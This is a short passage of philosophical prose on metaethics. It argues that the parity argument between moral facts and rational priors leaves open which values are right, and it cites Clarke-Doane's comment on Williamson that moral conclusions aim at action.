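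The parity argument has a similar limit, because it doesn't establish which values are right. If both of its premises are true, then strangeness, disagreement and the evolutionary history of our moral beliefs don't rule out moral facts. But this leaves open whether cruelty is bad or good. The comparison with rationality doesn't settle the question either, because we can believe that there is a right prior without knowing what it is. If the facts about priors only rule out extremes, the facts about value might do the same, and then two people could want very different things without either being mistaken.

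In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) observes that conclusions about what is good or rational, unlike conclusions in science, ideally lead to action. Someone deciding whether to kill one person to save five can learn from the parity argument that her question may well have an answer, but she will still have to work out what to do.
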